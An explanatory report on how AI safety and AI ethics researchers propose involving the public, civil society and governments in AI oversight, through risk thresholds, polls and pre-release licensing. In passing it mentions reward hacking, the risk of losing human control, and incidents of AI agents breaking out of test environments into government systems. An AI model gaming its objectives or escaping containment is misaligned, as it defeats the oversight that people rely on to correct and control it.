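# Public and civil-society participation in AI oversight: what AI safety and AI ethics researchers propose

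## The two communities and the forms of participation

Public participation in AI oversight includes any arrangement in which people outside the companies that build AI take part in decisions about it. It ranges from reading a company's published safety report to having the power to stop a product. Two overlapping communities of researchers and organisations have developed many of the proposals. The AI safety community is concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic risks from highly capable AI, including its misuse and the loss of human control over it. The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with harms to people and groups from AI in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of work, and with who holds power over the technology. Members of both want companies to stop making these decisions alone, but they disagree about who else should make them.

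Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into a set of engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers meant, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising work that people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, has strongly influenced the field's priorities. The community includes nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, METR and Redwood Research, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and teams inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, companies that other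 members of the community want governments to restrain.

The ethics community grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it gained momentum when systems in everyday use began to do visible and documented harm. Its researchers study fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy, and pay particular attention to the experience of the communities harmed. Many publish at two annual conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Its organisations include the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society.

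According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often explain a failure as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers attribute it to institutions that carry old inequities into new systems. This difference affects who should participate in oversight. Competent inspectors might find a badly specified objective on their own, but if the fault lies in whose interests the system serves, the people it has left out have a claim to take part in the repair.

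### The 2023 pause letter

The two communities had been in tension for several years before an open letter brought it to wide attention in March 2023. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and has gathered 31,810 signatures. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing and certification system, and liability for harm. FLI wrote that decisions about whether to automate all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

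The first work cited in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its four listed authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that FLI had addressed none of the existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. The four agreed with FLI that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI, but added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make them either. They named people who "should have a say": immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering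 AI outputs, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

FLI addressed such criticism the same day, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It listed discrimination, economic concentration and damage to labour among the harms that deserve work, pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act, and called present and future risks "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also said that its staff had written the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign.

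Neither side had proposed a procedure for ordinary people to take part in oversight. FLI's proposals gave roles to regulators, auditors and independent experts. Gebru and colleagues said who deserved a voice, but concretely they demanded regulation that would require companies to disclose training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products do. FLI has since moved some way toward addressing present harms and giving the public a role. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign, in a letter that addressed present harms and emerging threats together. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", though FLI does not specify how much buy-in would be enough.

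### What each community publishes

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the safety and ethics literatures, which is better evidence about thousands of researchers than a quarrel between a few prominent people. Its ethics collection holds 1,775 papers, the full proceedings of FAccT (942) and AIES (833) since both conferences began in 2018. Because the safety community has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started from an existing collection of safety papers and added work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. They stopped collecting in July 2025.

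The researchers then listed the risks and remedies that each field discusses, revising the lists over three rounds. The ethics list had 60 kinds of risk and 79 kinds of remedy, and the safety list had 56 and 70. Working in random order, one researcher read only the papers' titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories. Participatory methods, in which people with a stake in a system help to shape or judge it, appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers, as did work on institutional transparency and equitable decision-making. Other remedies appeared mostly in the safety papers, such as research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

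The gap is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. Researchers can consult the public without mentioning it in an abstract. A single annotator did the work, and nobody repeated it as a check. Two conferences represent all of AI ethics, while the safety collection draws heavily on laboratories that do mostly technical research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer strand that brings social science into safety work, where participation would be more likely to appear. Even within their collection, researchers in both fields study how to elicit human values and treat gathering requirements from stakeholders as part of building a safe system.

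Bo and colleagues studied the same difference by asking researchers about their own work, surveying 93 people in safety and ethics and interviewing 17. They recruited mainly through a conference that both communities attend. Technical researchers tended to value research with human subjects less than their colleagues did, and collaborated less across disciplines. That fits the gap in the literature, although studying people is different from sharing power with them, since the subjects of an experiment don't make its decisions.

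The two literatures are also becoming more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each document into a string of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the two collections were each year. Safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper more than ethics papers have moved towards safety. They caution that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform, which would increase the measured similarity even if nobody's views had changed.

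Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the tension. Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side, and disengagement means refusing to deal with its arguments. Under compartmentalised coexistence, the two communities share meetings and divide up the work without asking how the parts fit together. Critical bridging means setting out disagreements openly and collaborating where there is common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour this last approach for problems that both fields recognise.

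To count these, they had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, score the papers on two four-point scales: how directly each paper engages with the other field, and how far it combines the concerns of both. This time the model had the full text of all but 19 papers. It placed 95.4 per cent under disengagement. Of the other 163 papers, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Confrontation was more than four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers, but that comparison is based on only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers. The researchers checked 272 of the model's scores. Agreement was modest at first and rose to a respectable level after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements, so the final figure overstates how far independent readers would agree.

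Of the 38 safety papers that try to bridge the two fields, 13 discuss the idea that public oversight needs both knowledge and enforceable authority, for instance through audit standards that the audited companies do not write. Only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics does so. Ethics researchers have written a great deal about audits, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note elsewhere in the study, but seldom in papers that try to connect the two fields.

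### Are there really two camps?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, consider the division into two camps false. In the caricature, ethics researchers care about present social harms and dismiss AI's progress as hype, while safety researchers care about extinction and see only technical problems. Bristow and colleagues accept that some differences are real. Safety researchers generally expect that uncontrollable autonomous systems will one day be possible, whereas ethics researchers mostly consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to weigh the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to put first the people who already carry most of the burden.

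Bristow and colleagues object that these differences do not sort people into two groups. Researchers also disagree about how dangerous openly released models are, whether concentrated corporate power is antidemocratic, and how far societies can choose the path a technology takes. Someone's view on one of these questions does not determine their views on the others. Security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and people in the majority world often fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues also worry that sorting people this way will damage trust and make the subject partisan. One of their five suggestions for avoiding this is to create new processes for democratic governance, which they say could keep any single community from gathering too much power.

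Roytburg and Miller's figures lend some support to both pictures. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community, but 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used key terms from both fields. Researchers seem to take up the other community's subjects more readily than they write with its members. In a commentary excerpted by OODA Loop, Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, rejects the word "schism" because it implies that the two communities were once a whole, which Bender says they never were. The labels are still useful for describing what people study, but they are a poor guide to what a particular person or organisation wants done about participation.

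### Five degrees of participation

The idea that participation comes in degrees is much older than the dispute over AI. In *A ladder of citizen participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined citizen participation as a redistribution of power to people whom political and economic processes had excluded. Writing about urban planning in the United States, Arnstein arranged eight types on a ladder by how far citizens determine the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation that let officials "educate" or "cure" people. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, give people a hearing but no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

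Proposals for AI oversight need a shorter scale, with one addition.

| Degree | What the participant can do | Nearest rungs on Arnstein's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn about a system or a decision | Informing |
| Being consulted | Give a view that the decision-maker may ignore | Consultation, placation |
| Holding a seat | Vote in the body that decides, without controlling it | Partnership |
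| Deciding | Settle the matter, or block it | Delegated power, citizen control |
| Enforcing | Make a company or authority comply, through a court, a penalty or an order to stop | None |

Enforcement is a separate degree of participation because it doesn't always accompany the others. Someone may sue under a statute they had no part in writing, and a group may decide on a rule that no authority ever enforces.

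Arnstein put rubber-stamp advisory committees on the lowest rung of her ladder because officials used them to manufacture support. A seat on an AI company's advisory council is consultation at most, whatever its title, unless the members' votes bind the company.

Writers who have applied the ladder to AI find that participation in practice stays near the bottom. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users at the informing or consultation level at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports that come with no enforceable right to influence anything.

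Others have adapted the scale for AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) measures how much power over a given kind of decision has passed from a single authority to a democratic process. This includes the power to start the process. A company that asks for public input only when it chooses keeps that power, but would lose it if a binding process began automatically, for example whenever the company planned to deploy a new model. The framework also includes a tool for judging how much democracy suits a particular decision, so the top level is not always the goal. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses three levels, informedness, consent and agency, and argues that they should extend to people who are affected by a system but are not its main users.

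### Four kinds of participant

Any of the five degrees can belong to any of four participants:

- elected government, meaning legislatures, ministers and the agencies that answer to them;
- organised civil society, meaning groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions, rights organisations and campaigns;
- affected people, meaning those on whom a system acts or whose lives it changes, whether or not they use it;
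- the public at large, meaning the whole population, which can take part through a referendum, a survey or a citizens' assembly, whose members organisers choose by lot.

The 2023 dispute mixed up different ideas of who should have a say. FLI's complaint about "unelected" leaders points to elected government and its later demand for buy-in points to the public at large, while Gebru and colleagues meant the people affected. Companies that promise to involve "the public" face the same ambiguity because, as *Going public* (2023) observes, their products may affect several publics in several regions. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which excluded most civil-society groups, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) reads this as asking "safety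 for whom?", a question that talk of risks to all humanity can make seem irrelevant.

A proposal that strengthens one participant can weaken another. The immigrants on Gebru and colleagues' list, for example, generally cannot vote in the country whose border agency screens them. Moving decisions about AI from companies to elected government would not give them a voice, and might strengthen the government whose agency they need protection from. Citizens could also lose power if a statute made a regulator's approval of a model a complete defence in court, because government would then make the decision and injured people could no longer enforce the law by suing.

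An assembly drawn from the public at large can include few or none of the people a system affects. If a system harms one per cent of a population and organisers draw 100 people at random, the assembly will include one member of the harmed group on average, and the chance that it will include none is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Organisers can reserve places for the group, but the more places they reserve, the less the assembly mirrors the population and the weaker its claim to speak for everyone.

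Civil-society organisations are often the practical choice for participation because they can attend meetings for years and hire lawyers. But they can also displace the people they speak for. A government that has given a seat to a national charity may feel that it has heard from claimants or migrants, whose own views could differ. Arnstein, who wanted power for the poor, acknowledged how hard it is to organise a representative and accountable citizens' group among people who have good reason for distrust. Voters can remove elected officials, but not a charity's director or the members of an assembly. This makes charities and assemblies less accountable to the public, which is a stronger objection when they make decisions than when they are only consulted.

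## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A company that releases an AI model currently tends to decide for itself how much risk to accept on behalf of everyone the model could harm. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. Government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, according to *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the think tank CFG. Researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics want something similar for AI, but they disagree about which harms a limit should cover and who should set it.

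### How a risk threshold works

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explained how regulators and AI companies could use risk thresholds, which are limits on estimated risk already used in other dangerous industries. To set one, a regulator names a harm, the highest acceptable probability of that harm, and the period over which the probability applies. American aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI company would estimate its own risk and, if the estimate exceeded the limit, add safety measures and estimate again before going ahead.

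Many regulators set two limits on risk. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Less visible choices can decide which harms count. A risk limit covering 12 months would fit a company's business cycle, but a group building a biological weapon might need several years, so the limit would not cover its attack. The regulator also has to say which causes count. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule restricted to direct effects, which would cover harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers whom AI displaces.

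Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase that the model causes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that developers measure this increase against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If every company compares its new model with its previous one, the total danger can grow substantially without any single release appearing to add much.

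Regulators have set acceptable levels of risk by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, and the resulting limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A government could not determine by measurement alone which of these limits suits AI.

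### What companies use instead

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, which commit them to extra safeguards once a model can do a particular thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The threshold includes no figure for how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

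Koessler and colleagues accept that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating risk. Risk is hard to estimate because AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, and because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. They therefore suggest deciding first how much risk is acceptable and then working out which capabilities would raise risk above that level. Laws also use compute thresholds, such as the EU AI Act's 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, but Koessler and colleagues regard these only as a first filter for models that need closer attention.

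At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". They have done so inconsistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and noted that companies often used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of its policy had put off setting one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category without settling the question. Google DeepMind based its cyber threshold on the additional harm it expected, and OpenAI based its own on what the model could do, so the same model could cross one and not the other.

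Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that any company could exceed. For misuse, they multiply the number of attempted attacks a year by the probability of success and the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. The result also depends on how a company releases the model, since anyone who can download a model can remove its safeguards.

The inputs to this calculation are weak. For cybercrime, the starting estimate is about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other values for illustration. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

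This uncertainty affects who really decides how much risk is acceptable. If a regulator sets the limit but the company estimates the risk, the company can comply by estimating low. To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest having different people estimate different steps towards a disaster, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

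### An invented example

Suppose a country of 60 million people allows each developer's models at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. All these figures are invented, though the limit matches Britain's upper limit for dangerous substances. A developer exactly at the limit causes 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year.

If ten developers operate at the limit for ten years, or 100 developer-years, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, about 1 per cent, if the risks are independent. If the models share a flaw, accidents are more likely to happen together. A limit on each developer also lets the national risk grow with the number of developers. To hold the whole industry to 1 in 10,000 a year, the government would have to hold each of the ten to about 1 in 100,000.

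Meanwhile, the welfare office uses an AI system to decide 100,000 people's benefit claims each year, and the system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them. This almost certainly harms 2,000 people a year, or 20,000 over the decade if different people are affected each year. Some may lose their homes. But the system never meets the threshold, because it never causes an accident that kills 1,000 people.

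### What each measure misses

For the ethics community, the benefits system shows the problem with judging AI by its worst possible accident. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence of systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and of others that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Limits aimed at catastrophe would cover neither. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The 2,000 claimants refused benefits would have to lose over $500,000 each to reach that sum, and California counts only damage from a single incident.

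This gap exists because the choice of harm excludes the claimants, not because the harm to them can't be measured. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that thresholds necessarily centre on what people can measure. Nobody can count accidents that have not happened, but a welfare office can estimate how many claimants it wrongly refused by rechecking a sample of files.

Regulators in other industries often limit two kinds of risk. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people, and individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. The invented limit on accidents limits societal risk. Ten developers at that limit would cause one expected death a year among 60 million people, so each person's annual risk would be 1 in 60 million. That is far below the individual limit of 1 in a million that many regulators use. A benefits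 claimant's chance of being wrongly refused is 1 in 50. Although a refusal is less serious than a death, the benefits system is clearly the more immediate danger to the claimant.

Safety researchers can answer that averages hide what matters most about a catastrophe. Officials can reverse a wrongful refusal and pay what they owe, though perhaps too late for someone who has lost a home, but they cannot reverse 1,000 deaths, and many safety researchers fear something much worse. If the same limit of 0.1 expected deaths a year applied to an accident that killed all eight billion people alive, its annual probability could be no more than 1 in 80 billion. In a 2023 survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.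 Spread evenly over a century, 5 per cent is about 1 in 2,000 a year, some 40 million times that limit. Even if the researchers greatly overestimate the danger, a government that looked only at wrongful refusals would miss it.

An error rate can also mislead. If human officials had wrongly refused 3 per cent of claimants, the AI system would wrongly refuse 1,000 fewer people a year. It would count as an improvement under a limit on the increase in harm, even if most of the remaining errors fell on disabled claimants. Regulators can build fairness into a limit. American rules for oil and gas facilities, for example, set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators should not neglect discrimination just because it is hard to measure. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful that capability thresholds can protect fundamental rights, because testing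 a model alone may not reveal violations. They also report disagreement over whether such harms can be expressed in terms of risk management at all.

A government could limit both deaths and wrongful refusals without measuring them in a common unit, and it could ban some uses outright. The measures that AI safety and AI ethics researchers propose compete mainly for officials' time and attention.

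### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues, who work in AI safety, call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, but encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime. They mention that regulators can add public consultation. Ziosi and colleagues go a little further and say affected members of the public should help work out how to tie acceptable risk to actual harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) hopes that ranking risks in clear tiers will help developers, regulators and the public deliberate about acceptable levels, though clear tiers alone would not give the public a vote.

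In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded on 18 November that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Its call to "define the harms and acceptable risks" would allow ministers to include wrongful refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and nothing guarantees that a company will act when the institute's assessment differs from its own.

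The committee wants research, innovation and academic institutions to inform the Government's decision. Its summary gives affected people and civil society no similar role in setting the limit, although it proposes digital rights with "protections and remedies". People harmed by AI could enforce some rules without having helped decide how much harm was acceptable. This is a serious weakness in the invented example, because the government that sets the acceptable error rate also runs the benefits system. The committee also acknowledges that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

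In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute give another reason not to treat the state as a neutral judge. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only calculate the risk, and society's representatives should decide how much of it to tolerate. He regarded experts who took over that decision as a mark of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken it over because no elected body has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable.

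Khlaaf and Myers West argue that national security has made this worse. Officials and companies who believe the United States is in an arms race with China treat delay as more dangerous than an unreliable system. They accept tests of a model's general abilities in place of evidence that it is safe for a particular military task. Companies also change the meaning of established terms. Engineers use a "safety case" to show that a system meets a limit already set, but Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the limit. The company then influences both the limit and the evidence for meeting it. Because civilian and military standards affect each other, Khlaaf and Myers West expect lower military standards to spread to policing, energy and border control.

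Parts of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument are weaker than others. Their charge that safety is used to speed up military adoption does not fit the many safety researchers who have asked for a pause. They also dismiss loss of control as speculative, which has become harder to maintain since AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, incidents the Commons committee cites. Their nuclear precedent was less purely democratic than they suggest, because Starr, an engineer, personally recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. But their objection to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable does not depend on any of these points, and it applies equally if the danger is extinction.

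Khlaaf and Myers West propose bodies in which civil society, legislatures and judiciaries agree on how many deaths are acceptable and "to whom safety is afforded". This would give organised civil society a larger role than the Commons committee does. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that setting such tolerances can take years or decades, but do not explain who would decide in the meantime.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only with both scientific consensus and public buy-in. The public could therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists were satisfied, which is a much stronger role than consultation. But the statement sets no acceptable probability of harm, and it does not specify which country's public must agree or how anyone would establish that it had.

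### Can opinion polls supply the answer?

Opinion polls are the quickest way to look for public buy-in. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and dates | Sample and margin of error | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US goes too fast, too slowly or about right | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
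| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Whether US companies should stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
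| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Whether AI in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or about right | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

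Combined support for the current pace or a faster one fell short of a majority in all five polls, and was highest in the CBS poll, at 44 per cent. Pollsters published results by party for four of the polls. Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four, but in three of them most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. Austin cites another question in the Quinnipiac poll, on which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. These figures are evidence against any claim by a company or government that the public consents to the present course.

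The polls are a much poorer guide to what the limit should be. Quinnipiac and CBS asked similar questions about a week apart, yet 77 per cent chose to stop or slow down in Quinnipiac's poll and 55 per cent in CBS's. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for the delay, to allow time to evaluate safety, which probably explains part of the gap. A bigger problem is that all five pollsters asked about speed rather than acceptable risk. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about extinction, their job or their child's homework, and could favour a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. Choosing between those limits takes time and evidence, which is one argument for giving the question to a citizens' assembly.

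Like an assembly drawn at random, a national poll reaches few of the people most exposed to a particular system. A poll the size of Quinnipiac's would include about two of the 100,000 claimants in the invented example. All five samples were also American, although an accident with a frontier model could kill people anywhere.

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, which weakens some people's argument that experts should decide how much risk is acceptable because they know the odds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers it effectively zero. Even if every expert agreed on 1 in 10,000, someone would still have to judge whether a medical breakthrough was worth that risk,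 and whether the people taking the risk would share in the benefit.

Bearing the risk is a good reason for the public to have a say in how much is acceptable, but it does not entitle a majority to decide alone. Sixty million people could vote to accept a 2 per cent error rate that would apply to only 100,000 claimants. They could also reject a technology that would have saved a small number of patients. A legislature can make the same mistakes, though courts and later elections offer some chance of correcting them.

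Starr's division of labour, in which experts calculate and representatives decide, is the most workable of these arrangements, but calculating and deciding are harder to separate than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Whoever defines the harm, the period and the baseline makes value judgements before the calculation begins. If analysts prepare estimates only for mass-casualty accidents, ministers may never have to decide about wrongful refusals. Affected people therefore need to take part early, when officials are choosing which harms to estimate.

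## Government approval before release

A limit on risk has little effect unless someone can block products that exceed it. Under pre-release approval, a public authority must approve an AI model before its developer can release it, or has the power to block the release. Governments already regulate medicines and aircraft this way, and researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics have drawn on those examples. So have Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be subject to the rules they propose.

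Many proposals draw on the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) traces the agency's powers to a series of scandals. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to send the agency proof that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress made companies also prove that their drugs worked. Even a large company that can treat fines as a cost of doing business cannot sell a drug without the FDA's approval.

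### How an approval scheme works

A government must first decide which products need approval. Safety researchers usually suggest a compute threshold, so that a legal duty applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Engineers count this computation in floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). For a language model, they commonly estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the threshold that Anthropic proposes. Developers can therefore estimate before training starts whether the rules will apply. The alternative is to regulate by use, for example by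 requiring approval for systems of any size that screen job applicants.

The next step is to produce evidence. Drug companies and FDA staff agree in advance on end points, the measurements that will show whether a drug works, and the company then runs trials and submits the results. An AI developer might submit tests of what its model can do, a description of its safeguards and an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer, a private evaluator or government scientists could run the tests.

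The agency then decides, usually by a deadline. Lawmakers have to settle what happens if it misses the deadline, because the scheme is much weaker if the model is then approved automatically than if the developer has to keep waiting. After a refusal, the developer could add safeguards and apply again. The agency may also need the power to withdraw a model already in use, but the AI Now Institute found that the FDA becomes much less effective once a drug is on sale.

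A developer that is refused approval may want to appeal, and it can show a court how the refusal harmed it. People exposed to a dangerous model have as much reason to challenge an approval, but none of the main AI proposals explicitly gives them the right to do so.

### An early licensing proposal

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the case for licensing on safety grounds in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although they noted that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer. They argued that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power stations, would miss some of the worst risks. Developers cannot always predict what a model will be able to do, users keep finding new abilities after release, and safeguards can fail against determined users. Once a developer publishes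 a model, or a thief steals it, criminals can run it without belonging to any regulated sector.

Anderljung and colleagues considered two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work like drug approval. A developer would have to show that a new model met safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use new models internally. To get this licence, a developer might have to protect its models against theft and assess the risks before each new training run. The US government already has a similar scheme for dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

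They wrote that licensing would be justified only where evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They worried that premature rules would become rigid before anyone understood the technology well, and that a regulator without enough expertise would fall under the influence of the companies it supervised. Because regulation can strengthen established companies, they suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

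Under this plan, the public would take part mainly while officials were writing the standards. Anderljung and colleagues mention formal requests for comment, and want AI ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives involved in the drafting. They describe no role for the public in deciding whether a particular model gets a licence.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time for binding rules. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required transparency, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had since shown that frontier models seriously threaten cybersecurity. He compared such models to aircraft and proposed mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for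 four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for the four risks, publish documentation with each major release and report on their overall risk at least every six months. At least one independent evaluator would examine the models, read the unredacted reports and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

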